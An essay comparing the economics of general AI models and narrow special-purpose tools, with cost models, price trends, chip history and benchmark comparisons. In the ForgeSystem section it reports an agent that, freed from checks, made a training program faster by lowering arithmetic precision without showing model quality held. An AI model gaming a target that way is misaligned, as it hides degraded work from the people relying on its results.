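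In the Alignment Forum discussion *BASALT a benchmark for learning from human feedback*, a commenter suggests that a test of AI would be more interesting if designers didn't know the task in advance. BASALT is a set of challenges in the video game Minecraft, such as making a waterfall. One of its creators replies that in real-world deployment "designers do know the task in advance". The retailer's designer knows that the task is to answer customer queries, and can expect the parcel questions, but can't list all the rarer queries. Even a routine request has many variants. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a study of AI agents for call centres, generates some of them for its tests by making a software function fail or leaving out a piece of information.

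An invented example shows why the tail matters to a buyer. A retailer gets 10,000 queries a day. A narrow tool can answer 8,000 of them at $0.05 each, and staff answer the other 2,000 at $5 each. A general system can answer 9,500 at $0.50 each, which leaves 500 for the staff. The table also includes a combined setup, where the narrow tool answers every query it can and the general system gets only the rest.

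| | Narrow tool and staff | General system and staff | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | $400 | – | $400 |
| General system | – | $4,750 | $750 |
| Staff | $10,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total per day | $10,400 | $7,250 | $3,650 |

The general system costs ten times as much per answer as the narrow tool, yet it saves the retailer $3,150 a day. It adds $3,600 to the cost of easy queries that the narrow tool could have answered, but saves $6,750 on the 1,500 harder ones that it takes over from staff. With only the narrow tool, the tail is 20 per cent of the queries and 96 per cent of the cost, so the work looks narrow when measured by the number of queries but not when measured by wages.

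Using all three is by far the cheapest option if sorting the queries is cheap. The retailer then still wants a general system, but spends only $750 a day on it instead of $4,750. So special-purpose tools can take most of a general system's revenue from a customer who still finds it useful.

Errors can reverse the result. Suppose a wrong answer costs the retailer $20 in refunds and repeat calls. The general system gets 3 per cent of its answers wrong, while the staff and the narrow tool, which sends only approved replies, make hardly any mistakes. If the general system answers 9,500 queries, its 285 mistakes add $5,700 a day and bring the total to $12,950. The retailer would do better with the narrow tool and staff. At $20 per mistake, the general system has to keep its error rate below about 1.7 per cent to be worth buying on these terms. (If staff and both systems made mistakes at the same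 rate, errors wouldn't affect the comparison, because every arrangement answers the same 10,000 queries.)

The combined arrangement's cost advantage is harder to eliminate. Rare queries are presumably more difficult, so suppose the general system gets 10 per cent of its 1,500 wrong. At $20 each, the 150 mistakes raise the total to $6,650, still well below $10,400. Using the general system for rare queries would lose the retailer money only if the average mistake cost more than $45. A mistake about a gift receipt is unlikely to cost that much, but one about whether a heater is safe could well do so.

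The retailer also has to recognise the queries that need a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that an AI agent built for this achieved precision and recall above 90 per cent. Recall is the share of conversations needing a person that the agent hands over, and precision is the share of its hand-overs that were necessary. If both were exactly 90 per cent, the agent would leave 50 of the retailer's 500 hardest queries with the machine and pass 50 other queries to staff needlessly. The needless hand-overs would cost only $5 each. The missed queries are more worrying, and the paper says that emotionally nuanced cases may need human checks.

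Companies that use general models for customer service tend to make them follow set procedures. The agents in *Beyond IVR* that follow a structured procedure did better than agents with one fixed prompt, and they handle more than 6,000 calls a day. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed agent that must pass a series of policy checks at every turn. Its operators send unresolved conversations to human staff. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) relies more on a general system. It gives an ordinary coding agent written instructions and a knowledge base so that the agent can advise customer-service staff. The developers tested it on 132 real cases, and they improve it by editing text and data rather than retraining a model. Like the lawyers' contract reader, each of these products uses a general model to do one job.

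### Tasks too rare or too long to train for

Developers need examples to train a special-purpose tool. A program can learn Go by playing itself millions of times, but a company can't get that many examples of a product launch. If a manufacturer reviews 300 supplier contracts a year and one in a hundred contains an unusual liability clause, it will see that clause three times a year and need more than 300 years to collect a thousand examples.

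Training data is even scarcer for long tasks, because a developer learns whether an attempt succeeded only when it ends. A chief executive who enters a new market may wait three years for the result. By then the company's rivals and customers have changed, so the example is partly out of date. People manage such work without having practised it a thousand times because they bring skills from elsewhere, such as reading, planning and guessing what other people want. A general system could in principle do the same, by learning those skills from tasks with plenty of data and applying them to tasks with little.

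Defenders of special-purpose tools can reply that rare tasks often consist of common ones. Every contract has dates and payment terms, and a tool that extracts them gets thousands of examples from different companies. This reply works well for contracts but less well for entering a new market, where somebody still has to decide which common tasks are relevant and what to conclude when their results conflict.

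Rare tasks are also a problem for the buyer of a general system. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a hundred attempts, a company needs to see about 300 attempts without a failure. If the task comes up twice a month, 300 attempts take more than 12 years. A general system may be able to do the task without any examples, but the company will have to rely on the system's record elsewhere or have a person check each result.

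### Needs that nobody has foreseen

A buyer may also value a general system for tasks it can't yet foresee. Suppose a narrow tool costs $10,000 a year, and a general system that does the same job equally well costs $14,000. The buyer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new task will come up this year, and that another tool for it would cost $20,000. If the general system could do the new task at no extra cost, its option value would be the expected saving of 30 per cent of $20,000, or $6,000, which exceeds the $4,000 premium. If adapting the system to the new task would cost $8,000, the option value falls to $3,600 and the narrow tool is the better purchase.

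This argument is weaker because companies can rent most general models by the month or by use. A company can buy the narrow tool now and rent a general model when the new task appears, which gives it most of the flexibility without the premium. Paying in advance makes sense mainly when connecting a system to the company's records and training staff would take months, and the new task can't be delayed that long.

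Another, more philosophical reply is that the argument from unforeseen needs makes generality useful only as a means. The company wants adaptability, which is itself a particular ability. If it could own a separate narrow program for every task it will ever face, it would lose nothing by not having a general one. This seems correct, but a product can have a market even if buyers want it only as a means to something else. A company also can't assemble that collection of programs in advance, because it doesn't know which tasks to include.

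The reply does show what kind of breadth has option value. When an unfamiliar task comes up, a system with a hundred skills that it can extend may be more useful than one with a thousand fixed skills, which helps only if the task is among them. A buyer worried about unforeseen needs should therefore care more about how readily a system learns than about how many features it has.

### Work that is fixed and frequent

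Some work fits premise 1 in its strong sense. When a bank scores card payments for fraud, every payment has the same kinds of information, such as amount, place and time. The bank needs a single number for each payment in a fraction of a second. Customers later dispute the payments they didn't make, which gives the bank a constant supply of new examples.

Speech transcription is also narrow work. The task is the same whether the speaker is discussing tax or football, although a small share of cases involve unfamiliar names or accents. In factory quality inspection, a camera above a conveyor belt can photograph the same part from the same angle thousands of times a shift. Defects may be rare, but developers can train the tool on photos of good parts and have it flag anything that looks different.

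These tasks are usually steps in a larger job. After the tool flags a payment, someone may have to phone the customer, and after it flags a cracked part, someone has to find out why the parts are cracking. But the step itself involves no instructions from a manager or coordination with colleagues, so broader abilities add very little.

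## What one general system costs against many special ones

Premise 2 of the toaster argument is that a special-purpose tool does a specific task more cheaply than a general-purpose system. This is usually true per use, because a narrow tool can skip computation that its task doesn't need. But creating the tool also costs money, and so does creating another one for the next task. Which approach is cheaper overall depends on how many tasks there are and how often each one comes up.

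### A simple cost model

Suppose there are *K* tasks, and customers use AI *n* times for each. If developers build a separate tool for every task, the total cost is

*K* × (*Fs* + *n* × *cs*),

where *Fs* is the fixed cost of one special-purpose tool and *cs* is its running cost per use. If one general-purpose system does all the tasks, the total cost is

*Fg* + *K* × (*a* + *n* × *cg*),

where *Fg* is the general system's fixed cost, *a* is the cost of adapting it to one task, and *cg* is its running cost per use. The table works this out with invented but plausible numbers and 10 million uses per task.

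| | Special-purpose tool | General-purpose system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $500,000 for each task | $1 billion in total |
| Adaptation cost per task | – | $20,000 |
| Running cost per use | $0.001 | $0.01 |
| Cost per task, leaving out the $1 billion | $510,000 | $120,000 |

The general system costs ten times as much per use but still saves $390,000 on each task, so it pays for itself once it handles 2,565 different tasks. That is about one in seven of the 18,796 task requirements in the O*NET occupational database, although many of those tasks require manual work and few would reach 10 million uses.

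A buyer with a single task faces a different choice, because the general system's developer has already spent the billion dollars. The special tool costs $480,000 more to set up but saves 0.9 cents per use, so it becomes cheaper only above about 53 million uses. The bank with a million card payments a day reaches that number in less than two months, while the manufacturer with 300 contracts a year never will.

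So with these numbers, premise 2 is true for tasks with enormous volumes and false for most others. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | General system's saving per task | Tasks needed to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $390,000 | 2,565 |
| 1 million uses per task | $471,000 | 2,124 |
| 50 million uses per task | $30,000 | 33,334 |
| Adaptation costs $200,000 | $210,000 | 4,762 |
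| Each special tool costs $100,000 to create | –$10,000 | Never |

The last row matters most because the general system's whole advantage comes from the high cost of building special tools. If that cost falls far enough, the advantage disappears.

Buyers can choose between a special tool and the general system for each task. A task with a billion uses costs $1.5 million with a special tool and about $10 million with the general system, so a sensible buyer would have a tool built for that task and use the general system for smaller ones. The general system's seller would then keep most of the tasks but lose a large share of the uses.

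### Prices, quality and a rising fixed cost

Buyers pay prices rather than costs. To recover $1 billion from exactly 2,565 tasks, the seller would have to charge 3.9 cents per use on top of the running cost, or 4.9 cents in all. At that price, any buyer with more than 10 million uses would do better with a special tool. If the system served 10,000 tasks of the same size, a markup of one cent would be enough, and the special tool would win only above about 25 million uses. A general system therefore gets harder to undercut as it attracts more customers. The reverse is also true: if the biggest customers leave, the seller has to recover the same fixed cost from the rest. (Sellers of special tools charge markups too, especially when only one firm makes a tool for a given trade.)

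The model also assumes that both kinds of system do the work equally well. If the general system made one extra mistake per hundred uses, and each mistake cost a dollar, the extra mistakes would cost as much as running the system. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of system makes fewer mistakes.

The general system's fixed cost is also rising. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites a finding by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI's costs and capabilities, that the cost of training the leading language models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed cost of $1 billion would grow to about $12 billion in two years, and the break-even point would rise from 2,565 tasks to more than 31,000. Buyers who are content with an older model don't need the new one, but a developer whose rivals keep training new models may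 have to do the same, which would leave it little time to recover the cost of each.

### Economies of scope

Economists say that a firm has economies of scope when it can make several products together for less than it would cost to make them separately. John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the idea around 1980. For two products in quantities *x* and *y*, the condition is

*C*(*x*, *y*) < *C*(*x*, 0) + *C*(0, *y*),

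where *C* is the total cost of production. The saving usually comes from something that several products can share. A railway can run passenger and freight trains on the same track, so one company serving both needs less track than two separate companies would. In a general model, the shared part is what it has learned about language and the world. Sorting complaints and summarising contracts both require it to understand English, and the developer pays for that once.

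Sharing a model is only worthwhile if the extra computation on every use costs less than the duplicated training it avoids, just as sharing a railway track is only worthwhile if the trains don't delay one another too much.

George Stigler made a related point about factories in 1939. A plant designed for one level of output is cheapest at that level, while a more flexible plant costs somewhat more at that level but handles changes in output better. Stigler was writing about the quantity of output, but the same reasoning applies to variety. Suppose a company pays $500,000 each for tools to do ten tasks it expects, and only four of the tasks turn up, with 10 million uses each. The tools cost it $5.04 million in total. If it had instead adapted a general system to each task as it appeared, it would have spent $480,000 at cost.

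One could test premise 2 with real systems instead of invented numbers. GPT-3 is a good candidate because its developers compared it with the best specialised systems on many language tasks. An economist could compare the total cost of producing and running those specialised systems with the cost of GPT-3. The comparison should also include ease of use. A user could ask GPT-3 for a French translation in plain English, whereas a programmer who works with 40 separate tools has to learn how to give instructions to each one. GPT-3 would also accept tasks for which nobody had built a tool.

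Two problems would make the result hard to interpret. GPT-3 often did worse than the specialised systems, so the comparison would need to put a price on the difference in performance. And by 2020 many of the best specialised language systems were fine-tuned versions of a general model, such as Google's BERT. Charging the full cost of BERT to every system built on it would greatly overstate the cost of specialisation, but leaving BERT out would omit the cost of a model they all needed.

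### Broad training for narrow tools

Developers start from a general model even for narrow products largely because examples of a single task are scarce. Suppose an expert charges $5 to label each example. A tool trained from scratch might need 100,000 examples, which would cost $500,000 before computing costs. A model already trained on general text might need only 2,000, which would cost $10,000. Training only on examples of the task would probably be the most efficient method if a developer had a trillion of them for free, but few business tasks have close to that many. Machine translation systems face the same scarcity, and they translate languages with little translated text better when developers also train them on other languages.

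This is an argument for broad training, but the deployed product can still be narrow. A developer can use a general model to train a small one that does a single task. Suppose that training costs $50,000 and the small model costs $0.001 per use. At 10 million uses the total is $60,000, half the cost of the general system. The small model becomes cheaper than adapting the general system directly after about 3.3 million uses, compared with 53 million for a tool built from scratch.

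The developer of a general model may not earn much from the narrow products built on it. It can charge for fine-tuning or for access to the model. But some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and a firm that builds on one may owe the developer nothing.

### When one general system is cheaper

AISafety.info's *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?* argues that making a narrow AI for every task would be extremely costly and slow. It gives three conditions for generality to be a good option. Developers need an architecture (the basic design of a model) simple enough to scale up, as the transformer behind GPT has been. The general system also mustn't lose too much ability at narrow tasks or need too much extra computing power.

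The cost model makes the last condition more precise. For a single task, and setting markups aside, an existing general system is the cheaper choice if

*n* × (*cg* − *cs*) < *Fs* − *a*.

A general system is cheaper only if its extra running cost over all the uses is smaller than what the buyer saves by adapting it instead of building a special one. Whether it needs too much computing power therefore depends on how often it will be used. A general system that needs ten times as much computation can save money on a task with 100,000 uses and lose money on a task with a billion.

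A developer deciding whether to create the general system also needs the total savings across tasks to exceed *Fg*. This is most likely when there are a great many tasks of modest size, adapting the system to each takes days rather than months, and data for each task is scarce. Frequent task changes also help, because each one means rebuilding a special tool, while a general system may only need new instructions.

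### What happened with computers

Computers are the best historical test of this reasoning, because the industry moved from special-purpose machines to general ones and then partly back. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes both moves. Early electronic devices, such as radios and televisions, each did one job. ENIAC, completed in 1946, could in theory do any calculation, but its operators used it mainly for artillery tables and had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different problem. Storing the instructions in the machine alongside the data solved this, because changing the task then only meant loading a different program.

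General-purpose processors then improved in a cycle in which early buyers paid for better chips, which attracted more buyers, whose purchases funded the next improvement. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general purpose technology" for products that are useful in many fields and can keep this cycle going for decades. The first buyers of computers were in fields like defence and space. As Thompson and Spanuth report, more than two billion personal computers were eventually in use, and by one estimate processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since 1971.

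In the 1970s, many offices bought dedicated word processors from firms such as Wang Laboratories. These computers only produced documents, and they did it well. During the 1980s, personal computers with word-processing programs largely replaced them. A personal computer could also do the accounts, and sales to people who never used one for word processing helped pay for improvements every year. Makers of single-use devices couldn't match that funding. Smartphones later replaced pocket cameras, music players and satellite navigation units in much the same way.

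This counts against premise 2 in its general form, but the offices that gave up their Wang machines still wanted to type letters. They bought a special-purpose program to run on a general-purpose machine, and the AI equivalent is a product like the lawyers' contract reader. AI also differs in a way that favours special tools, because a general model may do a task less accurately than a model trained for it, whereas a personal computer runs a word-processing program exactly as written.

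Specialised chips came back where they offered a large gain in speed and the volumes were high enough. A graphics processor runs at about a third of the clock speed of an ordinary processor but can do about 100 times as many calculations in parallel. This suits work made up of many similar, predictable calculations, such as training neural networks. In 2017 the chip company Nvidia estimated that a graphics processor ran one such network at least 35 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The obstacle is the fixed cost, which Thompson and Spanuth put at about $80 million for a specialised chip made with leading technology in 2018.

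They calculated how many chips a buyer would need for specialisation to pay off. That number depends on how fast general processors are improving, because a buyer who sticks with them can upgrade to better ones, while a specialised chip stays the same.

| Specialised chip's speed | General processors improve 48% a year | General processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
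| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

General-purpose chips improved by 48 per cent a year when the industry's progress was fastest, but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. This slowdown cut the volume needed to justify a specialised chip that was merely twice as fast by more than nine-tenths. Specialisation stopped being a bad investment because general-purpose chips were improving more slowly, not because buyers had changed their minds about generality.

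Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These chips show that a product can be special-purpose at one level and general-purpose at another. A TPU is good for little besides the arithmetic of neural networks, but the networks it runs include models that can do thousands of tasks.

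Thompson and Spanuth expect some users to stay on general processors whatever happens. Some would gain little speed from a specialised chip, some have too little demand to justify its fixed cost, and some are too scattered to pool their demand. Cloud computing companies can help the scattered users by paying for a specialised chip and renting it out. Application companies do the same for small buyers of AI.

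### How fast running costs are falling

If the history of chips is a guide, the case for special-purpose AI tools depends on how quickly general models get cheaper. For a company with 20 million uses a year and the costs in the model, a special tool costs $480,000 more to set up than a general one and saves $180,000 in the first year. If running costs never changed, the tool would pay for itself in two years and eight months. If the running costs of both systems fall by 40 per cent a year, the saving drops to $108,000 in the second year and about $65,000 in the third. The total saving never exceeds $450,000, so the tool never pays for itself. If running costs fall by only 7 per cent a year, the tool pays for itself during the third year.

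Measurements over several years show that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen steeply. According to a Stanford report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and most sellers charge by the token. Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI compared six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that the price per token of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score.

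Price per token can mislead because newer models often spend thousands of tokens on reasoning. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of completing a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute a factor of about three per year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because those models were bigger and did more reasoning.

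A later Epoch study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, from September 2026, also measured cost per task and found that it had fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports the study's most striking example, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 per question in early 2025, and about 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score at $0.0004 per question.

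Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He used 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by about 40 per cent a year, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 per cent. All of that decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the old ones. The prices of models already on sale fell by only 7 per cent a year. From January to July 2026, his index of prices for equal capability didn't fall.

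Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but he couldn't tell from his data whether it rose or fell. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, taken in summer 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. An earlier version of his paper reported a per-task result, which he has since withdrawn. His work therefore doesn't contradict the falls in cost per task that the other two studies report.

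Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study tracks. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch follow the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The difficulty of the task matters too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on a science test fell by a factor of 31 a year, but the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7, which is very close to Zhu's 40 per cent. Epoch found that the cost of a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later, which is still a factor of nearly five a year.

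Most routine work that companies would give to a special tool is probably in the easier range, where general models became good enough some time ago. For that work, a fall of two to five times a year seems a safer assumption than 13 times. That would still ruin the investment in the example above.

Buyers only get these savings if they keep changing models. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes Epoch's own caution that real users don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. A company that switches has to test the new model on its own work, which is a new adaptation cost. If testing costs $20,000 and the new model is 40 per cent cheaper, a company that spends $100,000 a year on running costs recovers the money in six months. A company that spends $10,000 a year would need five years, so it may keep its current model, with a price that falls by 7 per cent a year or not at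 all.

At current prices, one cent per use seems about right for a short task on a leading model. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If a customer's letter and the instructions take 1,500 tokens and the reply takes 200, each use costs one cent. If the model also produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning, each use costs five cents, and a special tool becomes cheaper above about 10 million uses instead of 53 million.

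A buyer whose task doesn't require a leading model has much less reason to commission a special tool than the comparison with Opus suggests, because cheaper general models are available. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute* reports that a token price index from the firm Silicon Data stood at 97 cents per million tokens on 1 September 2026. At that price the 1,700 tokens cost less than a fifth of a cent, and the special tool from the model would need roughly 740 million uses to become the cheaper option.

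The extra reasoning is a concern for sellers of general systems because it raises the running cost of every use. The philosopher Toby Ord has highlighted this problem. Epoch AI replied that it might not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so quickly.

### Tools built by general agents

General agents can now write and test software, so they may make special tools much cheaper to build. Using the model's numbers and assuming 10 million uses, a special tool costs less than the general system if its fixed cost is below $110,000.

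He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeSystem*, put this idea into practice. Most of them work at ModelBest, a Chinese AI company, or at Tsinghua University. In their system, a general-purpose program handles a new kind of demand at first, while agents build a specialised replacement and a separate process checks it. The system switches to the replacement only if it passes. They consider a special tool worth building when

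*B* > *C*,

where *B* is the total benefit of the tool over the program it replaces, for as long as the demand lasts, and *C* is the total cost of building, checking and maintaining it, including any human work. Since nobody knows in advance how good the tool will be, the decision has to rest on expected values.

The tools in their experiments were pieces of software that make AI models train or run faster on particular chips. They were not AI models for particular business tasks. He and colleagues tested three kinds:

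- Training programs, each built for one model and one type of chip, got 5 to 33 per cent more useful work out of the chips than the established general-purpose programs.
- Programs that generate a model's text were on average 21 per cent faster than SGLang, a widely used general-purpose program, when measured alone, and 11 per cent faster when built into a working service.
- Low-level routines for single calculations matched or beat routines written by experts in 18 of 22 cases, with an average gain of 1.6 per cent.

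The gains were smallest in the last group, where human experts had already done the specialising. But a typical text-generating program took 14.7 hours of agent time and cost only $177. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, an 11 per cent speed-up saves about 20 cents an hour, so the program would pay for itself in a little over five weeks of continuous use. The $177 is the agents' billed cost and excludes human input and maintenance, which the condition also counts.

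Specialization can bring much larger gains when the general-purpose program has to handle more variety. He and colleagues cite another project, Bespoke OLAP, in which agents built database programs for fixed sets of queries. On two standard tests, these programs ran 11 and 45 times as fast as DuckDB, a general-purpose database.

Checking the agent's work may be the main expense. In one comparison, He and colleagues removed the procedures for controlling the agent's work and judging its results. The agent then made a training program faster by lowering the precision of its arithmetic, without establishing that the resulting model would be as good. They caught this because they knew what to look for. They acknowledge that testing and human involvement may remain costly even as agents get cheaper, especially for work without a reliable measure of success. Developers can test whether a faster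 database returns the right records, but they have no such test for a tool that drafts replies to grieving customers, so the savings from ForgeSystem may not extend to that kind of tool.

If agents make special tools cheap, buyers could move most of their high-volume work to those tools, and the market for general systems could become much smaller. In the cost model, a buyer who uses the general system 10 million times pays for $100,000 of computation. If an agent builds a replacement with $5,000 of computation, the seller of the general system needs 20 times as many such jobs to sell the same amount. Some of those jobs would be new, because some tasks are worth a $5,000 tool but not a $500,000 one. Rare tasks would mostly stay with the general system. Running a task 1,000 times on it costs only $10, so a special tool could save almost nothing.

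## Whether specialised systems do better work

A buyer may pay more per use for a system that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a company handles 100,000 requests a month and each mistake costs it $5. A system that handles one more request in every hundred correctly is worth an extra $5,000 a month. Premise 3 of the toaster argument is that the better system will usually be the special-purpose tool.

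The evidence covers two different kinds of specialised system. Engineers designed AlphaFold's architecture for one scientific problem, predicting protein structures. Google made its medical model, Med-PaLM, by fine-tuning a general model. If a system like AlphaFold does the best work, its developers may not have needed a general model. If a system like Med-PaLM does the best work, that also supports premise 3, but it is much weaker evidence that general models lack a market, because the system is built from one.

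### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even people are specialists. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet he loses to programs that aren't especially hard to write. They think people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

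This dispute matters less to buyers than it does to philosophers, because nearly everything a company wants done is something people can already do. The more relevant argument is about resources. A developer has a limited amount of computation and data, and whatever goes into one task isn't available for another. Goldfeder and colleagues support this with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. For any two search algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

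Σ*f* *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ*f* *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where *f* is a problem, *m* is the number of solutions the algorithm has tried, and *d* is the list of results it got. The sum runs over every possible problem. If one algorithm does better on some problems, it must do worse on others, and the differences cancel out.

The same idea applies to prediction. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one of the eight possible strings and by 1 in another, so every guessing rule is right on exactly four. But if digits in the real world tend to repeat, the rule "guess the last digit again" will beat the others. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every imaginable problem, but no buyer needs one. It gives patternless problems the same weight as all the rest, whereas the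 tasks that companies pay for have a lot in common, including language, arithmetic and facts about the world.

Negative transfer, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another, is a better reason to expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. Training on several tasks can improve all of them if they share a structure, but the tasks can also compete for the model's capacity or require opposite changes to its connection strengths. Many large models now reduce this problem by using only some of their parameters for each piece of text, with a learned router choosing which. Goldfeder and colleagues regard such models as evidence that breadth depends on specialisation inside the system. They may be right about the engineering, but customers still buy such a model as a single general-purpose system.

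They also point to ecology, where an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. But generalists such as rats and crows do very well, so the analogy supports the idea of a trade-off but doesn't show whether specialised or general systems will win.

Their main example from AI is AlphaFold. They think it highly unlikely that one AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either job. They report no experiment of their own, and AlphaFold's success doesn't directly test the claim, because it outperformed other specialised methods for predicting protein structure.

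*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a short essay written for a prize competition, frames the resource argument as a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks would beat one AGI on any real business or military objective, given equal data, computation and memory. The essay offers no data. The terms are also less favourable to the narrow networks than they look, because if the totals are equal, each network gets a thousandth of the computation and must spend part of it learning whatever the tasks share, such as English. The narrow networks would be a good bet if the 1,000 tasks had almost nothing in common.

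### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument on the other side in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that 70 years of AI research favour general methods that can use more computation. Researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method with more computation overtakes these programs.

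In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation did better. The same happened in chess, in Go, and in computer vision, where researchers had once designed programs to look for edges and simple shapes. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper; if it didn't, researchers would be right to rely on expertise.

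Sutton's lesson is about methods and doesn't settle which products are better. The machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 won by massive search, a general method, but it was a special-purpose tool that ran partly on special hardware. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson as a claim about methods. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

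*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay about economists' views of AI, argues that leading general models are the best available at virtually every task AI does well, with minor exceptions such as Go. It says that every few months someone announces that a specialised AI has beaten the leading models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and that the next GPT or Claude overtakes it a few months later. The essay gives no test results to support these claims.

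In the comments on the essay, a reader objects that even a very powerful model needs information about the particular job, and that supplying it already specialises the model. The author replies that one model could hold the experience for many jobs and switch between them. The author also thinks a job usually requires little knowledge peculiar to it, since most people become competent within six months to three years. Another reader points out that some of this knowledge is private, like a company's internal documents. This seems right, but it doesn't favour either kind of product, because a special-purpose tool needs those documents too.

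If general models do catch up within months, a specialised system's lead may not last long enough to pay for the system. The company in the opening example gains $5,000 a month from a system that makes one fewer mistake per hundred requests. If that system costs $50,000 to create, its lead has to last ten months to recover that cost. The value of specialising therefore depends on both how large a lead it gives in tests and how soon a newer general model removes that lead.

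### Finance and medicine

General models did well in early comparisons with specialised ones. In 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch on text that was about half financial. Later that year, researchers at J.P. Morgan and Queen's University in Canada tested GPT-4 on financial language tasks, and it did better on most of those for which BloombergGPT had a score. On conversational questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT about 43 per cent.

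GPT-4 was newer than BloombergGPT and almost certainly much larger, though OpenAI has never published its size. The comparison was useful to a bank choosing between the two, but it can't show whether BloombergGPT's focus on finance helped or hurt. A fair test would need a general model of the same size and age.

Med-PaLM 2, Google's specialised medical model, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. In November 2023, Microsoft researchers got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4, a general-purpose model, without any further training. Its error rate was about a quarter lower than Med-PaLM 2's. For each question, the researchers gave GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers and had it write out its reasoning. They also repeated the question with the answer options in a different order and took the most common answer. Neither company was neutral, since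 Google tested its own model and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which made GPT-4.

Microsoft's procedure was itself a form of adaptation, and it required a supply of medical questions with known answers. But the procedure can be used with new general models on the day they come out, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated for each one.

### Programming contests

Programming contests allow cleaner comparisons because hidden tests determine whether a program works. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth up to 100 points each. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

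OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system prepared for the IOI with general models from before and after it. The researchers made the system, o1-ioi, by training o1, a general reasoning model, further on hard programming problems. They also designed a procedure for choosing which of the model's thousands of candidate programs to submit. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and picked the most promising programs. The table gives each system's rating in simulated CodeForces contests.

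| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1, a general model | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, after further training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3, the next general model | 2724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, but o3, the next general model, was rated another 510 points higher. Both gains are large, since on this scale a contestant with a lead of about 500 points should finish ahead roughly 95 times in 100.

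The IOI results followed the same pattern. Competing in 2024 under the same rules as the students, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of the model's programs at random would have scored 156 on average. Later, o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal. For o3, the researchers simply took 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation to generate. o3 had also learned to check its faster programs by writing slow but simple ones, a technique OpenAI's engineers had partly built into o1-ioi by hand.

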